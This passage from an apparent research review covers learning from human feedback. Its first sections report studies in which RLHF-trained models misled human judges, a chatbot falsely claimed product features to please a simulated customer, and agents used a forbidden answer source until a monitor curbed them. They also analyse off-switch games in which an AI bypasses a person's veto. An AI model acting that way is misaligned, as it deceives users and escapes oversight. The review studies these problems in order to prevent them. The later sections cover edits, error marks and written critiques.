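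*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, who had three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of a model's outputs after it was trained with RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the setups with stories, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41% before.

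However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never received the stories. In about 87% of cases, the extracts given to the model being trained were too short for it to work out the answer. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model.

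The replication covered only one of the three setups and used no human judges. Still, the original result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reward model without access to the story can reward an answer only for sounding right, so the experiment resembles the situation in the theory. But even there the effect was fragile, because exploitation disappeared with the newer model while the stories were still missing, although that model learned little.

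*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping chatbot that was deliberately given product information the customer couldn't see. Another language model played the customer, chose what to buy, and picked the better of two conversations. As training went on, the customer's satisfaction rose, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. The chatbot learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

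Liang and colleagues then showed the customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the same kind of judgement. Satisfaction and real value now rose together, and the chatbot trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. The customer gave feedback in the same way as before, but had more information to base it on. The simulation can be imperfect, as long as nothing the chatbot says can influence it.

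Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave three small language models a search task and a forbidden source that contained the right answers. The models used the source less than 1% of the time before training, and almost 100% of the time after training that rewarded only correct final answers.

They then added a second model, which read the full record of the agent's work and wrote accusations that quoted the evidence. A third model checked the accusations, and the agent lost reward for each one it confirmed. Use of the forbidden source fell to about zero, and the trained agents answered 38–47% of questions correctly without it, up from 16–33% before any training.

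Written criticism wasn't enough to achieve this. When the monitor wrote similar accusations but didn't keep learning during training, the agents still used the forbidden source 25–97% of the time. But the monitor didn't have to be as capable as the agent. A 3-billion-parameter model successfully supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, probably because it could see everything the agent had done. All the judges in this experiment were models, so it doesn't show how well people would do with the same records.

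### Why an uncertain AI would accept a veto

A veto also depends on what the person knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) builds on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the original game, an AI considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or refuse it. The AI and the person want the same outcome. The outcome is worth u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and only the person knows u.

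A person who knows u approves the action only when u is positive. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the AI's other choices:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

Suppose the AI estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 5 and a 30% chance of being worth −5. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 3.5 on average, because the person blocks the action if it would be worth −5. An AI that maximises the shared payoff will therefore wait, and it has no reason to disable its off switch.

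This argument is weaker when people make mistakes. If the person answers wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 2.5, which is still better than acting. Above 30%, acting is better. An AI that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking and loses something whenever the person wrongly refuses. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfect, the AI leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

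A veto adds little if the person rarely notices danger. If people refused 13.6% of the bad actions, as the testers who faced planted commands did, and 3% of the good ones, waiting would be worth 2.1 in this example, barely more than acting without asking.

### The File Deletion Game

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an AI has code that might do it. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is either legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows the version, and only the AI knows the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

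| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average payoff of approving is −1 on version 1.0, so they refuse and get 0. On version 2.0 it is +2, so they approve. Each version comes up half the time, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

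The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then brings +3 or −1. With modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which brings 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible without messages. The AI therefore does best by bypassing the person on legacy code, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

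If either side can tell the other what it knows, they can run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But how much control the person has depends on who shares the information. The AI can always wait for approval if it reveals the type of code, but it never needs to ask if the person reveals the version instead. An approval prompt that shows everything relevant the AI knows gives the best result and keeps the decision with the person.

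Giving the person more information doesn't always give them more control. In a variant with three versions, the AI asks every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 4/3, and the AI asks half as often.

### Why a short message can reduce deference

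Garber and colleagues prove that a message from the AI doesn't always make asking more worthwhile. In some games, allowing one extra message changes the AI's best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

An invented example shows how a limited message can have this kind of effect. An AI has one of three scripts, and a person has one of three computers. Each knows which one they have but not which one the other has. All nine combinations are equally likely, and both know the AI's policy.

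| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script X | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Script Y | +5 | −2 | −5 |
| Script Z | −2 | +5 | −5 |

Without messages, the AI should always ask. The person then approves on computers 1 and 2, and the payoffs over the nine combinations total 10. If the AI ran script X without asking, they would total 9.

Now suppose the AI can attach one of two labels to its request. The labels are most valuable when they separate Y from Z, because the person should approve Y only on computer 1 and Z only on computer 2. That leaves no label for X. If the AI asks about X under one of the existing labels, the total is 12. If it runs X without asking, which is usually harmless, the total is 13. So the labels improve the outcome, but the AI now bypasses the person for one script in three. With a third label, the AI should go back to always asking, which brings the total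 to 14.

An approval prompt that fits only a short summary could create the same incentive. The AI may use the space for the distinctions that matter most, and when the summary can't describe an action well, the AI may score higher on the measure it is maximising by acting without asking.

### What the game assumes

Garber and colleagues' results depend on several simplifications:

- The person and the AI have exactly the same goal.
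- The person is rational and asking costs nothing, so there is no approval fatigue.
- The game lasts one round, so the AI can't learn from a refusal.
- Both sides know the rules, the probabilities and the payoffs.
- In the main results, both sides also follow the best possible pair of policies.

Garber and colleagues relax the last assumption by considering a person who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. Giving this person more information can still make the AI ask less often and can even lower the payoff. They don't know how often games like their examples occur in practice.

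The assumption that asking has no downside matters a great deal. In the earlier example with the inattentive testers, asking gained only 0.1, so if each question had a downside greater than 0.1, it would be better not to ask.

Garber and colleagues argue that a person may still mind when the AI skips a question, even though by assumption this gives them the highest payoff, because the payoff may leave out some of what they care about. The File Deletion table, for instance, doesn't count the value of knowing about every deletion before it happens, which someone might want even if it means some files don't get deleted.

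## What do edits and error marks teach that a verdict does not?

Someone who notices a fault can fix or mark it instead of rejecting the whole output. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from machine translation, where correcting a machine's draft is routine paid work.

### Turning a correction into a training signal

Suppose the assistant writes "Take up to 8 tablets daily" and the pharmacist changes the 8 to a 4. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities.

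The simplest way to use an edit is as a target text for the model to imitate. If x is the request and y* the corrected text, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

which is the log probability of each corrected word, given the request and the words before it. A mark comes with no corrected text, so the model trains on its own draft ŷ, and each word gets a reward δ:

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

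Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) found in *Correct Me If You Can* that rewards of 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones worked slightly better than 1 and 0.

Suppose that after "Take up to" the model considers only three numbers. With invented probabilities, one training step of the same size on each objective has these effects:

| Next word | Before | After a step on the edit | After a step on the mark |
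|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 32% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 11% |

The edit moves probability directly to 4, while the mark only takes it away from 8 and spreads it among the other numbers, so the wrong answer 2 gains a little too. In the same formula, a rejection would give every word −0.5. It would push down the 8 exactly as the mark does, but also "Take", "tablets" and "daily", which were fine.

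If developers treat the edit as a pairwise preference instead, DPO makes the corrected text more likely relative to the draft. The words "Take up to" are the same in both texts and cancel out, so the model learns only from the number and what follows it. Imitation, by contrast, also trains on the words the pharmacist left alone, as if the pharmacist had approved each one.

### Ten annotators, two ways to correct

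Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first user study of learning from error marks, which they compared with corrections. Ten native German speakers, eight of them translation students, each worked on a model's translations of 300 English sentences from TED talks. They corrected 100 translations, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for the rest.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have sped up the marking a little, but it probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

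To compare agreement, the researchers calculated the share of words the person had marked or changed in each response. They then used these shares to calculate Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Corrections | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between different people (α) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Agreement with oneself on repeated sentences (α) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
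| Sentences left untouched | 0.3% | 26% |

The model learned despite the low agreement on marks. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 sentences of each kind, then compared its new translations with reference translations using TER, BLEU and METEOR. TER counts the changes needed to turn one translation into the other, while BLEU and METEOR measure how much the two overlap.

| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU | METEOR |
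|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks placed at random | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Error marks worked nearly as well as the full set of corrections. When the corrections were cut to a fifth, which takes about the same effort to collect as the marks, the marks worked as well or better. But random marks produced about 40% of the improvement in translation edit rate (TER), so some of the benefit did not depend on where people saw errors.

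Another test casts more doubt on the value of knowing where the errors are. Kreutzer and colleagues gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words people had marked or changed. The scores stayed the same with corrections and fell only slightly with marks, so in this experiment knowing where the errors were added little to knowing how bad the sentence was. The share of marked or changed words still provides more than a verdict, because it is a graded score from someone who has gone through the sentence word by word.

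Training on error marks or corrections improved the translations modestly. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained model with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's translation in 43% of cases after training on marks and 49% after training on corrections, and the original's in about 35% of cases for both.

### What marks and edits leave out

People can't mark a word that isn't there. One English sentence in the study contained "ordinarily", which the German translation left out, so the annotator had nothing to highlight. Wrong word order caused the same difficulty. If the leaflet left out a warning about alcohol, the pharmacist could fix it with an edit but not with a mark. Some later interfaces work around this. *Pearmut* (2026), for example, instructs annotators to use a "missing" tag at the end of the sentence, which records that something is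 absent but not what it is.

Editors changed more than twice as many words as people marked as errors, including words in translations that were already accurate and fluent. They also overlooked errors of meaning in sentences that read well. For example, the model had changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the editor didn't correct it.

In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) found similar habits among professional editors. The editors changed 68% of the passages that a leading system had translated from English into German, but only 35% of those that human translators had written, although the human translations contained more serious errors overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in familiar phrasing. Editing raised the share of error-free machine passages from 34% to 46%, but it removed only about 4% of the major errors,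 half of which concerned accuracy, and it made some passages worse. An editor's leaving a word unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the word is right, yet training a model to imitate the edited text treats that word the same way as one the editor chose.

Annotators can also miss errors or mark correct text. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked only 56% of the errors planted in translations, although they gave the damaged version a lower overall score 86% of the time. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of crowd workers' marks and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts they couldn't quickly find in a long source text.

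### Getting more out of marks

Marking passages adds little time when people already have to read carefully. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to choose between two long answers, highlight what they liked and disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each new version was treated as preferable to the one before it.

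Judges rated a model trained on these preferences 169 Elo points above one trained on the plain choices, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. The annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same passages, but they may still have found each other's marks reasonable. The study used only 277 answers, and the gain reflects the combined effect of the marks, the reasons and the rewriting.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) tested more directly the value of knowing where an error occurs. Professionals had marked errors and rated their severity in about 30,000 translations for each of two language pairs. The researchers' method addresses two weaknesses of simple word-by-word rewards.

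The first is that a mark often covers innocent words. Suppose the pharmacist highlights "8 tablets", and the model gave "8" a probability of 60% and "tablets", once it had written 8, a probability of 99%. If training penalised each word separately with −log(1 − p), it would push harder against "tablets" than against "8", because "tablets" was more probable. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the whole marked passage:

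$$-|w|\,\log\big(1-p_{\text{span}}\big)$$

Here w is the severity and p_span is the probability of the passage, which is 0.6 × 0.99 in this case. The push against "8" is 40 times as strong as the push against "tablets" because changing the number is the easiest way to make the passage unlikely.

The second weakness is that the model also trains on the words after an error. Once it has learned to write 4, it no longer needs to know how to continue a sentence that contains an 8. Zhang and colleagues leave those later words out of training, which helped a lot when translating from English to German but not from Chinese to English.

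They compared this method with DPO on pairs built from the same marks, where the translation with the lower total of errors won. These are the English-to-German results on an automatic error score:

| Training | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.20 |
| Preference pairs from the marks' totals | 3.79 |
| Imitating all the translations | 3.57 |
| Marks with their positions | 2.94 |

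For Chinese-to-English translation, marks and pairs tied on this score, but marks did better on a second one. The position of errors therefore mattered more here than in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues. Possible reasons include the professional annotators, the far larger dataset and the better method of assigning blame for errors.

Developers can also train a model to predict error marks and use its predictions as rewards. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* that word-level rewards from such a model produced better translations than a single score per sentence, according to both automatic measures and human judges.

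Google used this approach to train its released TranslateGemma models. According to the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), a model trained on professional translators' marks supplied word-level rewards, alongside four other sources of reward. Human evaluators found the largest TranslateGemma model clearly better than the general model it came from in seven of ten language pairs, about equal in two and worse in one. Google also added other training data, so the result doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

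A model's error marks can differ greatly from people's. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors, only 14% of the text it marked overlapped with what people had marked.

### Imitate the edit, or just prefer it?

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that edits should be a more reliable source of preferences than ordinary comparisons. An annotator who compares two plausible translations may find one more fluent and the other more faithful, while an editor starts with one text and creates a second that is meant to be better. The researchers also tested several ways of training on edits.

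In English-to-Russian translation, preference training alone raised an automatic quality score from 85.5 to 89.7 out of 100. Training the model to imitate the edited text raised it to 95.3, and following imitation with a mix of both objectives raised it to 95.9. Preference training only has to make the edited text more likely relative to the draft, so if both were very unlikely at first, the model may still write neither. Imitation makes the edited text likely, and preference training then makes the model less likely to repeat the draft's mistakes.

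Imitating edits becomes a problem when the edits are out of date. A company may have years of edits to an old system's translations, while its new model already produces better translations than most of the edited ones. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Amazon, where the old edited translations were worse than the new model's in most respects but better in a few, such as following the company's style guide.

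Their method lowers the probability of both the old draft and the old edit, but lowers the draft's more. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and limits how far each word's probabilities can drift. For English to Hindi, the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks changed as follows:

| Training on old edits | Change in percentage points |
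|---|---|
| Imitation | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

A language model did the checking, and professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Style and fluency improved most, while the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points in the human evaluation. For English to Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected edits that improved style, the gain was 4.6 points.

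### Learning from everyday edits

People who use a writing assistant edit its drafts for their own purposes, so the developer gets these corrections without paying annotators. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use them without retraining the model. Their method, CIPHER, works in four steps:

1. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief".
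2. The software stores the description with the document it came from.
3. For a new task, it finds the most similar past documents and combines their descriptions.
4. It adds the result to the assistant's instructions.

The user can read the description and correct it, which isn't possible with a change to the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 playing a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. This is how much the simulated user had to change over 200 tasks, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

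| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for every document | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past edits shown to the assistant | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, using a single description of a user's preferences was worse than learning nothing. A user who wants playful summaries of news for children doesn't want the same style in notes on a Wikipedia article. CIPHER avoids much of this problem by keeping track of context, but its results are still far from those in the last row. In a check with three real people, participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% when the assistant knew the preference. The researchers had given them the preference to edit for, so this doesn't test how well CIPHER infers people's own preferences.

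*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) used the same two tasks to study what happens when developers do retrain the model. It points out that one edit provides three kinds of feedback: a target text, a preference for that text over the draft, and a measure of how much the user had to change.

Whether it is better to train a model to imitate edits or to use preference training depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose an editor turns any draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least γ. Misra and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about how people edit, that the gap between the edited texts and the ideal ones is then at most 1 − γ times the gap for the drafts. If γ is 0.9, a model that imitates the edits perfectly is left with at most 10% of the original gap. If γ is 0.2, it may be left with 80%, however many edits it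 sees. Preference training doesn't have this limit, because it only requires the edited text to be better than the draft, not ideal.

They simulated thorough editors, who fixed everything they disliked, and partial editors, who fixed only some of it. After training, a thorough editor corrected each model's drafts. The figures show the average amount changed, relative to the length of the draft:

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
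|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much worse for summaries when the editors were partial, as the theory predicts. Using both objectives was far better for summaries but not for emails. Misra and colleagues therefore suggest training several models and letting the software learn from new edits which one to use. This approach was never the best in the table's four settings, but its worst result was closer to the best than any other method's. The users were all language models, and real people may edit less consistently.

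### What did the edit mean?

These methods assume that an edit reflects a lasting preference. The pharmacist's change from 8 to 4 could have several explanations, each with different consequences:

| Reason for the edit | What should change |
|---|---|
| One-off fix: this patient's prescription is for 4 | Only this leaflet |
| Factual correction: 4 is the limit for this medicine | Every leaflet about this medicine, for all users |
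| Lasting taste: this pharmacist prefers cautious limits | This pharmacist's leaflets, but nobody else's |

The size of an edit doesn't show which explanation is right or how much the change matters. When a user changes less than a set amount, CIPHER treats the description it used as confirmed. Correcting the dose changes only one digit, so CIPHER could count it as a sign of satisfaction. If training penalized larger edits more, rewording the greeting would count as a bigger failure than the wrong dose.

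Repetition helps to separate these cases. If the pharmacist makes the same change for many patients who take one medicine, it is probably not a one-off fix. If the change appears only in this pharmacist's leaflets, it is more likely to be a matter of taste. But waiting for repetition means making the error again, which is a bad idea when the error concerns a dose. The software could instead ask whether the change applies to this leaflet, this medicine or everything the pharmacist writes, and would probably get a useful answer with one click.

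### When the learner has no feature for the problem

A learner can also misinterpret a correction because it cannot represent the reason for it. Research on robot arms shows how this happens. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), people corrected a robot arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot treated the push as evidence of what the person wanted and replanned the rest of its movement.

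The robot describes a path ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as its height above the table, and gives each feature a weight θ. If a push changes the planned path from ξ to ξ′, the robot updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi')-\Phi(\xi)\big)$$

A feature gains weight if the push increased it and loses weight if the push decreased it, and α sets the size of the change.

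Suppose the arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, and the robot has features for height and the tilt of the cup but none for the laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and the arm happens to drop from 40 to 30 centimetres. Height is the only feature that changed, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup lower. Next time, it carries the coffee over the laptop again, but lower. More pushes like this would only strengthen the mistaken inference.

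In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot checks how well its features explain a push. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed it straight down. A hard sideways push is an inefficient way to lower the cup slightly, so the robot assigns the push a low β, the reliability parameter from the Boltzmann formula, and hardly changes its weights. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't protect the laptop. The robot also can't tell from one such push whether a feature is missing or the person was clumsy.

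*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, lets people teach the robot the missing feature. A person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak, such as the far end of the table. The robot trains a small neural network to give earlier positions on the route higher values than later ones. After a few routes from different directions, it has a rough measure of closeness to the laptop and can learn from pushes that depend on it.

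A writing assistant can have the same gap. The hidden preferences in Gao and colleagues' experiments all concerned style, tone and format. A learner that considered only explanations of that kind would have to use one of them to explain the change from 8 to 4, perhaps a taste for smaller numbers. If the assistant noticed that none of its explanations fitted well, it could ask the pharmacist why and learn that doses have to match the prescription.

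## How can a model be trained on written criticism, and does it help?

A written comment can in theory carry far more information than a click, but a model can learn from that extra information only if the training method uses the words. Developers have found several ways to use them, and in most published experiments the resulting models did better than those trained on scores or labels alone. In most of those experiments, though, the critic was another language model, often a much larger one. Tests with human critics are rarer, and their gains are smaller or less certain.

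### Better second drafts, same first drafts

An assistant can use written criticism to revise its answer, but training has to improve its first attempt. When the pharmacist writes "copy doses from the prescription, never from memory", the assistant can read the comment and correct the leaflet. After training, it should also follow that advice when it writes a different leaflet for next week's patient, before anyone has commented on it.

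A rejection is easy to train on, because the algorithm can make the rejected text less likely. A comment is harder because it isn't a leaflet. Making the comment itself more likely would only teach the assistant to write comments. Developers therefore convert it into something else:

| Method | What the pharmacist's comment becomes |
|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | A corrected leaflet for the model to copy |
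| Condition on the feedback | A label attached to the leaflet, which the model reads during training |
| Distil second answers into first ones | Corrected leaflets, weighted by how much better they score than the first drafts |
| Update a reward model | A lesson for the model that grades leaflets |

### Imitating the revision

The oldest of these methods for large language models appeared in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, then tested it with paid annotators on summaries of Reddit posts:

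1. A model summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
4. The model estimates how well each revision follows the comment, and the software keeps the best one.
5. Developers train a model to write that revision from the post alone.

The last step deals with the main difficulty by leaving out the comment and the first summary, so the model learns to write the improved version on its first attempt.

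The method needs a model that can act on a comment, which was an obstacle at the time. In a test where models had to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%.

Evaluators then compared each trained model's summaries with good summaries that people had written:

| Training on 5,000 examples | Preferred to the human summary |
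|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the first summaries) | 22.5% |
| Imitating the first summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating the revisions | 31.3% |

The second row involves no human feedback, and the revisions scored only four points higher. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the comments could have added anywhere from almost nothing to several points.

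A more direct test supports the same conclusion. When the model revised its summaries without seeing any comment, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with the comment, and to 69.1% with the best of five revisions. The model could therefore make much of the improvement unaided, but the comments did direct its changes. Revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint 49.6% of the time when the model had seen the comment and 30.8% when it hadn't.

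Comparisons did better than comments in this study. The same annotators had chosen between two other summaries of each post, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on those choices. Generating 64 summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward beat every model in the table. Combining this method with training on comments did best, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the human ones 50.8% of the time, though this figure comes from a separate evaluation.

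This is one of the few experiments that collected both comments and comparisons from the same people on the same number of posts. But it doesn't test them on equal terms. Picking the best of 64 requires generating 64 summaries for each request, and choosing between two summaries probably takes an annotator less time than writing a comment.

### Keeping the comment in the training data

Later methods kept the comment in the training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the request, a critique of the first answer and the revised answer together, so that the model learns how a given criticism should change a text.

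A related method trains the model on each output paired with the comment it received. The assistant would train on the bad leaflet labelled "dose doesn't match the prescription" and on a good one labelled "dose correct, easy to read". After training, the developer adds the second label to every request, and the model writes the kind of leaflet that received that label. This makes some use of bad leaflets without teaching the model to imitate them. But the developer has to know in advance which praise to include, and a label that doesn't mention alcohol may do little to stop the model from leaving out an alcohol warning. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models trained to follow criticism may follow it when it is wrong.

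A model can also learn to use criticism better while still needing it just as much. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained models as students in conversations about maths problems. Whenever an automatic check marked the student's answer as wrong, a teacher commented and the student tried again. The student earned a reward if it reached the right answer before the turns ran out. The same model could play both roles because the teacher was given the solution and told not to reveal it. In tests of this set-up, the teacher revealed the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

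After this training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the teacher's comments on a hard maths test almost as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The skill also carried over to programming and puzzles. But with another model, Gemma 3 12B, ordinary reinforcement learning improved first answers just as much, and this training did better only in later turns, after the teacher had commented. A pharmacist using such an assistant would need fewer rounds of comments to get a leaflet right, but would still have to comment on the first draft.

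### Distilling second answers into first ones

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, aim directly at the first answer. They call their setting RL from Text Feedback. Let x₀ be the request, y₀ the first answer, c₀ the critique and y₁ the second answer. The model writes y₁ after reading x₁, which contains the request, the first answer and the critique. Ordinary training on such conversations maximises the total reward for both answers:

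$$J_{\text{multi}}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,y_0)+R(x_0,y_1)\big]$$

A model can raise this total just by getting better at second answers. Song and colleagues want a high value of something else, the reward for an answer written without any critique:

$$J_{\text{single}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[R(x_0,y)\big]$$

Their first method, self-distillation, treats the second answer as a demonstration of what the first should have been. The model writes y₁ with the critique in view, and training then changes the probability of writing y₁ from the request alone. For model parameters θ, the change follows

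$$A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)$$

Here A is the advantage, the answer's score minus a baseline. Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The usual choice of baseline causes a serious problem.

### Why the usual baseline stops the learning

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same request and uses their average score as the baseline. The obvious way to apply this to second answers is to subtract their average score from each one's score.

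Suppose the assistant writes eight leaflets from one prescription and two have the right dose. After reading a comment on each, it gets all eight right. The second answers all score 1, so their average is also 1 and each has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The model learns nothing from them, so its first drafts will be as bad as before, even though the comments corrected every wrong dose.

If the chance of a right second answer is p and the group has N answers, the chance that all the scores are equal and the lesson is lost is

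$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

With eight answers, that happens 66% of the time at p = 0.95 and 92% of the time at p = 0.99, so the model learns less as the critic improves.

Song and colleagues repair this by subtracting the average score of the first answers instead. In the example that average is 0.25, so each corrected leaflet has an advantage of 0.75:

| Right first drafts, of 8 | Right second drafts, of 8 | Usual baseline: advantage if right / wrong | First-answer baseline: advantage if right / wrong |
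|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 / none wrong | +0.75 / none wrong |
| 2 | 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 / none wrong | 0 / none wrong |

With this baseline, the model stops learning from correct second answers only when its first answers are already correct.

The second answers come from a model that has read the critique, but the training is meant for one that hasn't. The textbook correction for this mismatch multiplies each update by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), the chance of writing the answer without the critique divided by the chance with it. For a long answer, this is a product of one ratio per word. If each of 200 words were 5% less likely without the critique, the product would be about 0.00004, and a few answers with unusually high ratios would dominate the training. Song and colleagues drop the correction, which biases the updates slightly but worked better in their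 tests than keeping a limited form of it.

They also tried training the model to imitate only the correct second answers, which is close to what Scheurer and colleagues did. This worked less well than self-distillation, probably because the model learns nothing from second answers that are still wrong.

### Learning to predict the critic

Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. The assistant would read its own leaflet and learn to produce "the dose doesn't match the prescription". This runs alongside ordinary training on both answers, with a weight λ:

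$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{multi}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

Song and colleagues use a simplified model of early training to offer an explanation for why practice at criticism would improve the answers. If the model being trained succeeds with probability ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the direction in which rewards should push it. On one of their puzzles, the untrained model succeeded 0.1% of the time, which would mean about 1,000 attempts. Every failure comes with a critique, so critiques can shape the model's internal representation of the problem long before rewards become common.

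A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers without outside help. On a logic puzzle and a maths test, this self-criticism raised accuracy further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

The learner in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These are the scores for first answers, with no critique available:

| Test | Before training | Scores only | Ordinary two-answer training | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
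|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
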